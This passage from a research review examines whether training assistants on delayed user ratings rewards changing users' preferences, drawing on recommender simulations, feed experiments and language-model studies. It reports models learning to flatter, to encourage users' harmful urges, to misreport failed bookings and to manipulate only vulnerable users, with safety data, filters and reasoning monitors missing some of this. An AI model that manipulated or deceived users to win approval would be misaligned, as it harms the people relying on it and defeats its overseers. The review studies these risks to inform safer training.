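This makes short horizons safer in some ways. A change in self-image that takes ten conversations can't earn reward in training that covers only three. Even if a system could influence someone quickly, a short horizon may leave too little time for the gains to exceed the losses, as in Bob's first two steps.

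But a short horizon can also hide the harm that influence does. In the paper's clickbait example, a system chooses between ordinary news and clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, and engagement then falls. A system that looks one step ahead picks clickbait, while one that looks further ahead avoids it until the end, when there is no later engagement to lose. According to Carroll and colleagues, this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for experimenting with longer horizons. Final reward also discourages clickbait, since the person looking back would be disillusioned and give a low score. Clickbait resembles the flattery that people come to regret, and a delayed rating should work well against both.

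Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait could, however, teach the system to make people addicted. The incentive to influence users can also rise and then fall as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, leaving the user alone gains one point per step, while influencing them loses ten points on each of the first two steps and then gains nine, eight, seven and so on. Influence scores higher only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no problem with either and might wrongly assume that 10 was safe.

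### The delay before a rating

The horizon, a stretch of the assistant's behaviour, is easy to confuse with the delay, which is the time between the end of that behaviour and the user's rating of it. Asking a user about a single reply six weeks later gives a horizon of one step and a long delay, whereas adding up a year of thumbs-up clicks gives a very long horizon and no delay.

Carroll and colleagues' final reward has no delay either, because it uses the user's standards straight after the last step. In Bob's case, a week's delay would remove the system's incentive to influence him. Bob recovers when the system does nothing, so after a week of this he would look back at the conspiracy content with disgust and score every piece of it at −100.

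Now suppose that Bob's conversion survives the delay with probability *p*. Each piece of conspiracy content then earns an average of

100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 100 points.

Leaving him alone still earns 10 points per step, so influencing him earns more if *p* is above 0.55. The system might convert Bob by a method that lasts 30 per cent of the time or by one that lasts 90 per cent. If he gives his rating immediately, both methods earn 100 points per step. With the delay, the first earns −40 and the second earns 80. The delay therefore protects Bob from the method that usually wears off, but it also makes the training favour the method that usually lasts.

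The calculation also assumes that Bob has no contact with the system during the delay, but many people use an assistant every day. If the system can keep showing Bob conspiracy content until the survey arrives, *p* will be close to 1.

Delayed ratings could also lengthen the assistant's planning horizon without anybody intending it, even if it is trained on one reply at a time. Suppose developers train a model to predict the six-week rating from an unfinished conversation, and the assistant always picks the reply with the highest prediction. Each prediction depends on what is likely to follow that reply. Carroll and colleagues show that if a recommender system works this way and its developers keep retraining the predictor on the results, its behaviour approaches that of a system that plans over the whole period. Their argument requires accurate predictions and a fairly stable environment,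 which developers may not have.

### Scoring by the user's original standards

Initial reward seems to solve the problem, because the system gains nothing from winning over a later version of the user. It would protect Bob as long as he started in his natural state. It would probably protect Mara too, since when she first asked about the quarrel, she would have given a very low score to losing her brother.

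Scoring by the user's original standards goes wrong when those standards are bad. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him one. If he stopped believing the theories, the system would push him back, against his wishes at that point. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them without it. Asking for his preferences again every few months might not help, because the chatbot may have kept them from changing.

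Initial reward can also lead a system to change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek has always wanted to be a poet but never pursues it, and he would hate the life if he did. By his original standards, the best thing an assistant can do is push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he gets. Under final reward, the best policy is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, presumably because he admires poets again as soon as he no longer has to be one. An assistant might thus raise a late rating by influencing which preferences the user has when giving it.

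Carroll and colleagues compare five further objectives and find that each either leaves some incentive for bad influence or risks making the system too cautious to be useful. They doubt that any such formula could work everywhere, and they support this with a case that has the same structure and numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she has exercised she is full of energy and glad of the nudges. She even wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired and unwilling. As in Bob's case, nudging scores −100 before the change, from tired Diana, and +100 after it, from energised Diana.

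Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Final reward favours influencing both of them, and initial reward favours influencing neither. Since the two cases are mathematically identical, no formula that uses only these numbers can treat them differently. Carroll and colleagues don't insist that the system should nudge Diana, because she may have a right to her evening on the couch. But anyone who wants to separate the two cases needs to know how the change came about or whether it was good for the person, and the same is true for Mara and Tom.

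### What the model leaves out

The examples show that an objective can reward bad influence, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues chose the scores because they seemed plausible, and different scores can remove the incentive. For example, if the converted Bob gave conspiracy content only +5, leaving him alone would score higher under final reward.

Another assumption of the model is that the system's designers know how people score things and how each action changes those people. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their negative result, because choosing an objective is hard even for someone with perfect knowledge of the user. That seems right, but it also means the model can't be used to predict what an assistant with incomplete knowledge would do. The no-contact baseline is also idealised, because without the assistant, Mara might have asked a friend, who would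 have influenced her too, or a different chatbot with the same habits.

Another difficulty is that θ combines beliefs with preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) extends the model by giving beliefs their own variable and dividing preferences into layers, from passing wants to lasting values. If Mara approves only because she believes something false about her brother, developers could in principle ask how she would rate the conversations if she knew the truth. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar objective. This approach wouldn't help if her preferences had changed instead.

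Kanwal and Tran also propose a different use of late approval, as a constraint. A policy would be acceptable only if the user's dissatisfaction, judged by their preferences at the end, stayed below a set limit. An assistant would then gain nothing by raising approval beyond what the limit requires. It could still meet the limit by changing the user, so the proposal adds other constraints, including one against manipulation. They present this as a sketch, and someone would still have to work out how to measure these things in a real person.

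Late opinions deserve more trust if people's underlying preferences stay the same and they are only getting better at acting on them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation through an observer who watches someone start out making poor choices and improve with practice, and tries to infer what that person wanted all along. The paper proves that particular methods of inference come with guarantees for some kinds of learner, and that no such guarantee is possible in other cases. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote both this paper and the one about Bob, which give different reasons why a person might behave differently in June. The observer in the newer paper only watches, whereas an assistant talks to the person whose preferences it is supposed to learn.

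Finally, an influence incentive means that the best possible policies influence the user, but training may never find those policies. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the assistant tries, and the assistant is unlikely to stumble on a ten-week plan to change someone's self-image. Delayed ratings would make such a plan even harder to learn, because late outcomes are hard to trace to particular replies. Carroll and colleagues treat it as an open question whether real recommender systems discover harmful long-term strategies. But the assistant needed no such plan with Mara. A reward model that had linked leading questions and praise to later approval could reinforce each of those replies separately.

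## What did recommender-system research find about shifted preferences?

Recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos, posts and articles a platform shows each user, raised an early worry that a system might change people to earn more reward. Platforms usually reward these systems for engagement, such as clicks and likes, and companies including YouTube and Meta have used reinforcement learning to raise engagement over the long run instead of on the next click. A recommender can raise engagement by learning what a user likes, or by changing what the user likes if some tastes are easier to serve than others. For example, a platform may have far more videos for one taste than for another, and people with strong preferences may click more than people with mild ones.

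A click is a much cruder signal than a delayed rating, but both come from a person the system has already influenced. Researchers could simulate clicking users long before they could simulate a convincing conversation, so the most detailed measurements of this problem come from recommender systems.

### Two early simulations

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, considered a recommender whose developers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by predicting clicks better or by making users more predictable. If it is trained to maximize only its immediate reward, it usually behaves as if it had no reason to change its users. Krueger and colleagues asked whether a routine change in the training method could alter that behavior.

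The researchers tested this with a simple game. In every round, the learner can take an extra half point, but it then loses a whole point in the next round. A learner that is rewarded only for the current round should always take the half point, and with the basic training method it almost always did. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often gave up the half point, although each still learned only from the current round's reward. One likely reason is that learners that happened to give it up had higher scores at the next comparison, so the procedure copied them.

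A toy news service gave a similar result. By design, the top article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users visited more or less often depending on how much the article interested them. Some drift was therefore bound to happen. With population-based training, the recommender became more accurate, and users' interests changed faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks correctly, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit changes in users' interests. Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between groups of users, so that none would benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

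Companies that build assistants also choose between versions. Suppose a developer gives several versions of a chatbot to different users and keeps the one with the best ratings six weeks later. A version that happened to change its users in ways that made them rate it higher would have an advantage, even if nothing in its training had taught it to plan ahead. Krueger and colleagues pointed out that the problem can arise whenever training uses human feedback, because changing people's preferences is one way to make them easier to satisfy.

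In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied a system that could plan ahead. It recommended 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a point for every click. The five simulated users had different clicking habits. The "strong left" user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a 75 per cent chance.

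Suppose eight right-wing posts are enough to bring the strong left user to the limit. Those eight would get about 0.8 clicks between them, and 22 left-wing posts after that would get 16.5, for a total of about 17.3. Showing left-wing posts from the start would get only 12.

The system learned such a plan. With left-wing users, it tried out centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed what sort of user each was. It then showed mostly right-wing posts, which these users rarely clicked, and in the second half it showed left-wing posts to users who had by then moved further left. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarise the centrist user this way, and recommended what that user already liked. The same three phases appeared with four users who had not been part of the training.

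Kasirzadeh and Evans compared this system with a much cruder method, which shows random posts for the first ten steps and then sticks with whichever source has done best. Both got a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying, because the system kept settling on the manipulative plan even though other plans got about as many clicks. But the result also suggests that the manipulation added few clicks. The comparison can't show how few, since the random posts will have polarised some users by accident.

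The assumption that opposing views polarise people is also disputed. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026), whose own model makes a similar assumption, acknowledges that controlled experiments have found little evidence of people moving away from views they disagree with, and that exposure to such views has sometimes reduced hostility between political camps. So the simulation shows that a standard learning algorithm will exploit a way of changing users if one exists, but not that opposing views actually polarise people.

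### Scoring the same items by different preferences

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how a recommender's success depends on which version of the user judges it. Their simulation represents preferences and items as directions on a circle, like compass bearings. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at right angles to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step, the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user usually picks one that suits them fairly well.

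Users' preferences then change by a rule adapted from economics. Users expect future selections to resemble the current one, and they gradually come to like what they expect to get.

All users started with preferences near 130 degrees. The team made users choose more consistently when their preferences were near 270 degrees, and to a lesser extent near 80, so a recommender could get more engagement from them there. When items were selected at random, most users drifted towards 80 degrees. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove them to around 270, more than a third of the way round the circle. A recommender that maximised engagement one step at a time pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly.

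A company can't observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether it could estimate these changes from its records. They simulated 10,000 users for ten steps each and kept only the data a real platform would have, the selections offered and the items chosen. They then trained a neural network on 7,500 of these records to predict each user's next choice. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences from the record so far, and a fixed formula for how people choose turns that estimate into a prediction.

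The trained network can forecast how a new recommender would shift users' preferences before anyone uses it. It predicts which item a user would choose from the recommender's first selection, adds that choice to the user's record, and repeats the process for each later selection. Averaging many of these simulated histories gives an estimate of how preferences would shift across the whole user base. The network's estimates were nearly as good as those of an ideal observer who knew the true rules, and they stayed fairly accurate when the assumed formula for how people choose was somewhat wrong. But the method needs a formula of this kind, because different preferences can lead to the same choices.

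Carroll and colleagues then had to decide which changes to discourage. They compared users with two versions of themselves that seemed reasonably safe, instead of trying to define bad changes. One version keeps the user's initial preferences. The other has the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations. The researchers call shifts under random recommendations "natural preference shifts" and treat them as an approximation to having no recommender.

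Let *E* be the total engagement, scored at each step by the preferences the user has at that step. Let *E*₀ be the score that the same items would get from the user's initial preferences, and *E*ₙ the score they would get from the natural ones. The penalised objective is

*E* − ν₁(*E* − *E*₀) − ν₂(*E* − *E*ₙ),

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the two penalties. If a user loves an item that they would have loved anyway, it costs the recommender nothing. If they love it only because their preferences have changed, the recommender loses part of the reward. The team gave the three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting both penalties to one third. The objective then becomes (*E* + *E*₀ + *E*ₙ)/3, so the recommender is in effect maximising the average verdict of three versions of the same person.

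The results below come from recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users, and the scores use those users' true preferences.

| Whose preferences score the items | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-run, no penalty | Short-sighted, with penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at each step | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial ones | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
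| The natural ones | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

A company that looked only at the top row would choose the long-run recommender without a penalty, which scores 7.49, over the one with a penalty, which scores 5.28. By the standards users began with, the recommender without a penalty scores −0.08 and the one with a penalty scores 6.21. Users would score about zero on average if they received random items and had no choice, so the recommender that pleased its users most did about as well as random items by their original standards. It did slightly worse still by the standards they would otherwise have developed.

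This is the closest anyone has come to measuring approval that a system gains by changing the preferences of the people who rate it. A delayed rating would be closer to the top row than to the second, because it comes from users whose preferences have already changed. The match isn't exact, because the top row shows real-time reward and a delayed rating is more like final reward, which the study didn't report.

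The sums in the bottom row tell us little because the penalised recommenders were trained on exactly that sum, so it is unsurprising that the long-run one did best on it. The table does show that the penalty worked as intended, but also that engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30 per cent, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised long-run recommender also scored higher by users' initial preferences than by their current ones, presumably because it was still serving their old tastes after they had begun to move on, which is a mild form of reward lock-in.

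The method still worked when the team used the learned network in place of the true rules, but the network's estimates were too high. It gave the long-run recommender without a penalty a score of 1.28 by initial preferences, when the true figure was −0.08, and 2.05 by natural preferences, when the true figure was −1.09. It ranked the recommenders in the right order, so a company using it would have chosen the better one but believed that the worse one was fairly harmless.

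These numbers don't measure how strongly real recommenders influence people. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive, and they say that not every real setting is like this. Their users also had to pick something at every step and could not close the app. Their definition of natural preferences is debatable too, because random selections also influence people. And both comparisons count against a recommender that helps someone discover an interest they would never have found alone, even if they value it highly.

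### What happens to real users

Field experiments can test part of this account by measuring whether changing a person's feed changes their attitudes. Some of the largest took place on Facebook and Instagram. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions spread, summarises two of them. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) showed people less content from politically like-minded sources, and Guess and colleagues (2023) showed people fewer reshared posts. Neither change made attitudes less polarised. Bocconi University's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* reports that switching off Facebook's algorithm during the 2020 US election had no measurable effect on political attitudes.

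A feed may still affect how people feel while they are reading it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, researchers asked people after each post how they felt about their own political side and the other side. Posts chosen by X's engagement algorithm made people feel warmer towards their own side and colder towards the other than posts from a chronological feed did. The researchers say it is unclear whether this lasts, and note that Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on such feelings between two weeks and three months after their own experiment began. They add that if ranking encourages people to write angrier posts, people switched to a chronological feed in that experiment would still see those posts, so comparing them with people who kept the ranked feed would miss the effect.

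The clearest evidence of lasting influence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published in *Nature*. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to either the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, for seven weeks in 2023. According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X’s algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification did not detectably change. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* also reports no significant effect on hostility between the parties.

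People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm promoted conservative content, and people who saw it began to follow conservative activists. They still followed these activists after the algorithm was off, so the chronological feed kept showing them similar posts. This might also help explain the Facebook result, since that experiment switched an algorithm off for people who had already been using it.

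The asymmetry may also reflect who was using each feed before the experiment. According to La Nación, 76 per cent of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomised which feed people used next but not which one they started with, so people who had stayed with the algorithm may differ from those who had avoided it. The algorithm may never have had much effect on those who stayed. A direct test of persistence would switch the algorithm on for a random group, switch it off again and survey the same people some months later.

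Researchers have also changed attitudes by replacing the way posts are ranked. The News Minute describes a 2025 experiment in which X users saw fewer posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan hostility. Their feelings towards political opponents shifted by just over two points on a 100-point scale, a change the researchers estimated would normally take about three years. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment, tested five alternative ranking methods against ten outcomes chosen in advance, including mental health, political knowledge and support for partisan violence. It found significant effects on three: polarisation, positive experiences on the platform and active time there.

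*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment, a kind of evidence between simulations and field studies. Participants' choices kept updating a ranking, and combining personalisation with a reward for engagement led to more ideologically extreme consumption and a more divided audience. This setup is closer to the incentive in the simulations, but the experiment measured what people consumed, which is not the same as what they have come to want.

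The simulations go far beyond what these experiments have observed. Carroll's simulated users ended up with preferences far from those they started with, because moving them there increased engagement. On X, some opinions moved by a few percentage points in seven weeks, and the results give no evidence that the algorithm promoted conservative posts because conservative users would be easier to engage later. It may simply have ranked highly whatever was getting reactions. To confirm the simulations, researchers would have to show that a recommender trained on long-run engagement changes people's tastes more than one trained on immediate engagement, and that it gets more reward because of this change. None of these field experiments tested that, and their reported results don't show whether people whose opinions had moved were glad of it.

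### From feeds to conversations

The same incentive applies directly to assistants, but they influence users by very different means. A recommender selects from items that already exist, and in Carroll's simulation it could make only six kinds of selection. A video platform could show Mara one video after another about toxic siblings, but she would have to decide for herself that they described her brother. An assistant can make that connection for her, using details she has supplied, and answer her doubts as she raises them.

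Discussion may change people's attitudes more than a feed does. *Opinion dynamics* describes an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues (2024) in which people in Britain discussed immigration over Zoom. Groups of like-minded people became more extreme in their opinions and more hostile towards the other side, while mixed groups became less hostile. The participants were talking to other people, and an assistant that agrees with everything may not have the same effect as a like-minded group. But the chatbot conversations that weakened conspiracy beliefs for two months had a larger and better-documented effect than most of the changes to feeds.

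Recommenders and assistants can both keep a record of a user's past. A recommender uses the record to choose the next item, while an assistant can put it into words and pick which parts to mention. It might remind Mara of what she wrote about her brother on her angriest evening and never bring up the evening when she missed him.

For delayed ratings, the most important difference between assistants and recommenders is probably that an assistant can comment on the user's choices. Someone who spends a month watching conspiracy videos may later be embarrassed by it, but a recommender rewarded for clicks isn't penalized for that. An assistant can tell Mara that breaking with her brother took courage and that she has grown. That affects how she will judge the change in herself, which is what the delayed rating measures. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that she might not notice where this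 view of herself came from.

Recommenders can learn to influence people much more easily than conversational assistants can. They choose from a limited set of options and repeatedly get feedback, a click or no click, within moments. So a small simulation in which a recommender learns to shift preferences is weak evidence that an assistant would learn to do the same from sparse, delayed user judgments.

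It would also be harder to detect a shift in preferences caused by an assistant than one caused by a feed. A platform can estimate natural preferences by showing some people random items, but an assistant that replied at random would be useless, so there is no equally simple way to estimate what its users would prefer without it. Transcripts make up for some of this. A reader could see from Mara's transcripts how one-sided the questions were, whereas a feed made up entirely of harmless posts can have its effect only through the selection, which nobody can see by reading the posts.

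## What has been observed in language models and their users?

Language models trained on the approval of simulated users have learned to manipulate some of them, which shows that training can produce manipulation that earns approval. Real users have given high ratings to conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, even when those conversations appeared to have left them with false beliefs. This suggests that people can act on a false belief and stay pleased with the assistant that encouraged it. Neither result comes from ratings collected after a delay.

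### Training on simulated approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what an assistant might learn from user feedback. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already been through safety training, and trained it on ratings from simulated users in four kinds of conversation.

| Conversation | What the simulated user brings | What the assistant learned to do |
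|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A strong urge to drink, gamble, steal or do something similar | Encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, table or room, when the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Claim that the booking worked, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

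Another language model played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each batch of conversations, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the assistant towards the thumbs-up examples and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with the updated assistant. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only a good or bad label for each reply, which a thumbs button provides.

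The assistant behaved well in nearly all conversations at the start, but began to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards says she is thinking of selling medication from work to pay for more. The trained assistant calls her plan clever and tells her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Williams and colleagues saw similar changes when they trained larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

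Training produced this behaviour even though it could only reinforce replies the assistant happened to generate. But the manipulation takes only one or two replies, so the experiment is not evidence that training could also produce a plan that takes weeks. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten steps, training became unstable, and harmful behaviour did not increase much compared with short conversations.

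The advice conversations come closest to a delayed rating, because the user could act on the advice before giving some of the ratings. If the user took the risk, the simulation made the experience pleasant, which could raise later ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but many risky choices do go well at first. Someone may enjoy online gambling for six weeks before it becomes a problem, so a rating at six weeks could reward the assistant that encouraged it.

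The assistant could succeed without changing any of these simulated users. The therapy users already wanted encouragement and rewarded the assistant for giving it. Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming" and distinguish it from deeper, more lasting influence on a person's preferences or values. Their experiment shows a model learning to exploit approval that people are already inclined to give. To manipulate people persistently, a model would also have to create lasting approval.

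### Finding the users for whom it works

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would not approve of an assistant that encouraged it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom rated good advice highly. Short profiles described the vulnerable minority as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

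Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose vulnerable users rate encouragement 9 and good advice 4, while everyone else rates encouragement 3 and good advice 8. If 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, these are the average ratings:

- Good advice for everyone: 7.92
- Encouragement for everyone: 3.12
- Encouragement for vulnerable users and good advice for the rest: 8.02

An assistant that can't tell users apart scores best by giving good advice, but if it can tell them apart, it scores slightly higher by harming a few of them. A company that watched only the average score would see it rise by a tenth of a point, which looks like an ordinary improvement.

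The assistant could learn which users were vulnerable without being told. In a follow-up where half of the users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues made the two groups' profiles differ only in favourite colour, and the assistant learned to treat people who liked red as vulnerable. In another version, the opening messages gave no clue, so the assistant had to learn about each user during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 per cent of those with the others, so its mistakes also harmed people who would not have rewarded it.

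Delayed ratings could create the same incentive to manipulate selectively. If most people regret a particular kind of manipulation by the time they give a rating, a policy that treats everyone alike would learn to avoid it. But an assistant that could recognise the people who will still approve could manipulate only them, and their ratings would show the least sign of a problem. This is an extrapolation, since the simulated users gave their ratings during the conversation.

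### Why the safeguards fell short

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing ordinary safety data into the training, but this made little difference, even when safety datasets supplied up to three-quarters of the training data. The trained models did score better on standard tests. Even without the safety data, however, tests for sycophancy and toxicity had often failed to detect the harmful training, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from those of the original model. The test questions didn't resemble the conversations in which the assistant misbehaved.

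The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before they could count as good examples. This often helped, but no version of it worked everywhere. In the booking conversations, it stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned instead to raise doubts about the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The second model missed much of this, although it could see that the booking had failed and had been told that the user couldn't.

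For delayed ratings, that substitution matters more than the failure rate, because the filter removed a deception that users would eventually have discovered and the assistant replaced it with one they might not. A traveller will learn that a booking is missing by the time they reach the hotel desk, and will then give the assistant a terrible rating. Someone whom the assistant talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking tool was broken, and may be glad to have stayed at home.

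Reading the assistant's reasoning would not reliably have exposed the problem either. When Williams and colleagues had the trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, that reasoning almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. A monitor that looked only for malicious intentions would usually have missed these replies. The written reasoning also may not reflect how the model arrives at a reply.

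### Evidence from newer models

Later research has asked how much training on human preferences contributes to sycophancy in general. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that sycophancy often increases after such training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes more mixed evidence. Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, found sycophancy in models trained only to continue text, but the blogger nostalgebraist did not find it in OpenAI's models of that kind. If some sycophancy comes from imitating human writing, improving the human ratings used in training may not be enough to remove it.

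*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* also reports a test on moral conflicts in which 11 models affirmed whichever side the user took in 48 per cent of cases. If Mara's brother had described the same quarrel to the same assistant, it might well have told him that he, not Mara, finally saw clearly.

Benchmarks now measure manipulation directly. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 scenarios such as consumer choices and major life decisions. GPT-4o played a user with a set personality and particular weaknesses, and the tested model received an instruction about its goal that the user could not see. After four turns, an AI judge scored the dialogue from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies.

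Four models averaged more than 30 out of 150 for manipulation. All four ranked highly on a public leaderboard of general ability, but GPT-5.4 ranked just as highly and scored lower for manipulation, so a more capable model need not be more manipulative. Flattering feedback was among the most common strategies, while flat denial of facts never appeared in 13,000 dialogues. Flattery and steering leave users less to discover afterwards than plain falsehoods do.

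The simulated user also tended to give in more when the judge scored manipulation higher, with a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the user's independence. A simulated user's responses don't show how a person would respond, and a four-turn dialogue can't show whether an effect would last. Yue and colleagues measured what models do under hidden instructions, and Williams and colleagues measured what models learn from approval given during the conversation. Neither team trained a model on verdicts that real people gave weeks later, which a direct test of the problem with delayed ratings would require.

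### What Claude's users approved of

The best evidence about real users comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, who studied about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify and summarise the transcripts. A quick screening kept about 7 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 then graded each one for three ways in which it could lead a user astray. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these rates for the most severe cases:

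- **Distorted beliefs**, in about 1 conversation in 1,300. The assistant confirms something false or unfounded, for instance that the government is plotting against the user.
- **Distorted value judgements**, in about 1 in 2,100. The user hands over moral questions, such as whether they are a good person, and the assistant pronounces on them.
- **Distorted actions**, in about 1 in 6,000. The assistant makes personal decisions for the user, or writes the messages that carry them out.

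These are rates of potential harm, because a transcript rarely shows what happened to the user. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

Some of the patterns closely resemble Mara's case. In one group of conversations, Claude called users' partners toxic or narcissistic and told the users to leave, and users ended relationships based on this advice. The beliefs Claude risked distorting were most often about what another person thought or felt, and the risk most often came from Claude agreeing with what the user already suspected. In conversations about persecution, users built theories in which any evidence counted as confirmation, much as Mara might discount her brother's warm letters.

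Anthropic stresses that these users are not passive victims, since they ask "am I wrong?" and "what should I do?" and seldom object to the answers. Their participation makes the cases less sinister than a hidden plan to change someone, but it doesn't rule out manipulation. A person who asks whether she is wrong wants an honest answer. If the assistant agrees with her because agreement has earned good ratings, she can't see that reason and will take the agreement as evidence that she is right.

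Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations (about 720 in the sample), roughly a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent (about 270) and no signs of distorted value judgements.

To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers ran the same classifiers on a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between October 2024 and November 2025. About 80 per cent of all ratings were positive.

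| Type of conversation | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | Above average |
| Signs of distorted value judgements | Well below average |
| Signs of distorted actions | Well below average |

The researchers' summaries of the December conversations suggest a reason for the difference. In about 50 cases of distorted action, users had typically sent a partner, a relative or someone they were dating a message that Claude had written or coached. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 cases of distorted belief, users had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or similar claims, and appeared to have acted on them. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages, and the consequences included lost money, legal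 trouble and isolation. Most of these users still believed the claims and expressed no regret.

This is the closest match to Mara's answer in data from real users. People who sent a message in someone else's voice could see from the reply that it had gone badly. People with a false belief also met bad consequences, but could interpret them through that belief. For example, someone who thinks that colleagues are conspiring against them will not be surprised to lose their job.

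### How much the ratings can show

Part of the contrast follows from how the researchers defined the groups, so it is not a clean test of what users come to recognize over time. A conversation counted as a case of distorted action only if the user expressed regret, resentment or some recognition that the action had not been their own. People who regret what an assistant led them to do tend to give it a low rating. The definition excluded anyone who sent a message written by Claude and remained happy with it, even if the message had been a mistake.

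The high ratings from users who adopted false beliefs may have a similar explanation. The signs that a user had adopted a belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and one user thanked Claude for saving the day. People who say such things are likely to press thumbs-up. Users who briefly believed a false claim and then saw through it may have left no such sign or stopped replying. So the study shows that some people are led into false beliefs and stay satisfied, but not how common this is among misled people.

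Each rating also comes from the same conversation as the signs of harm, and the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to the next. Some time must have passed in the cases of regret, because the user left to send a message and came back to complain. But views can change over a longer period. A person who is still enthusiastic about a conspiracy theory in the conversation where they adopted it may think differently six weeks later, and a user who regrets a message on the evening they sent it may later be glad that the relationship ended.

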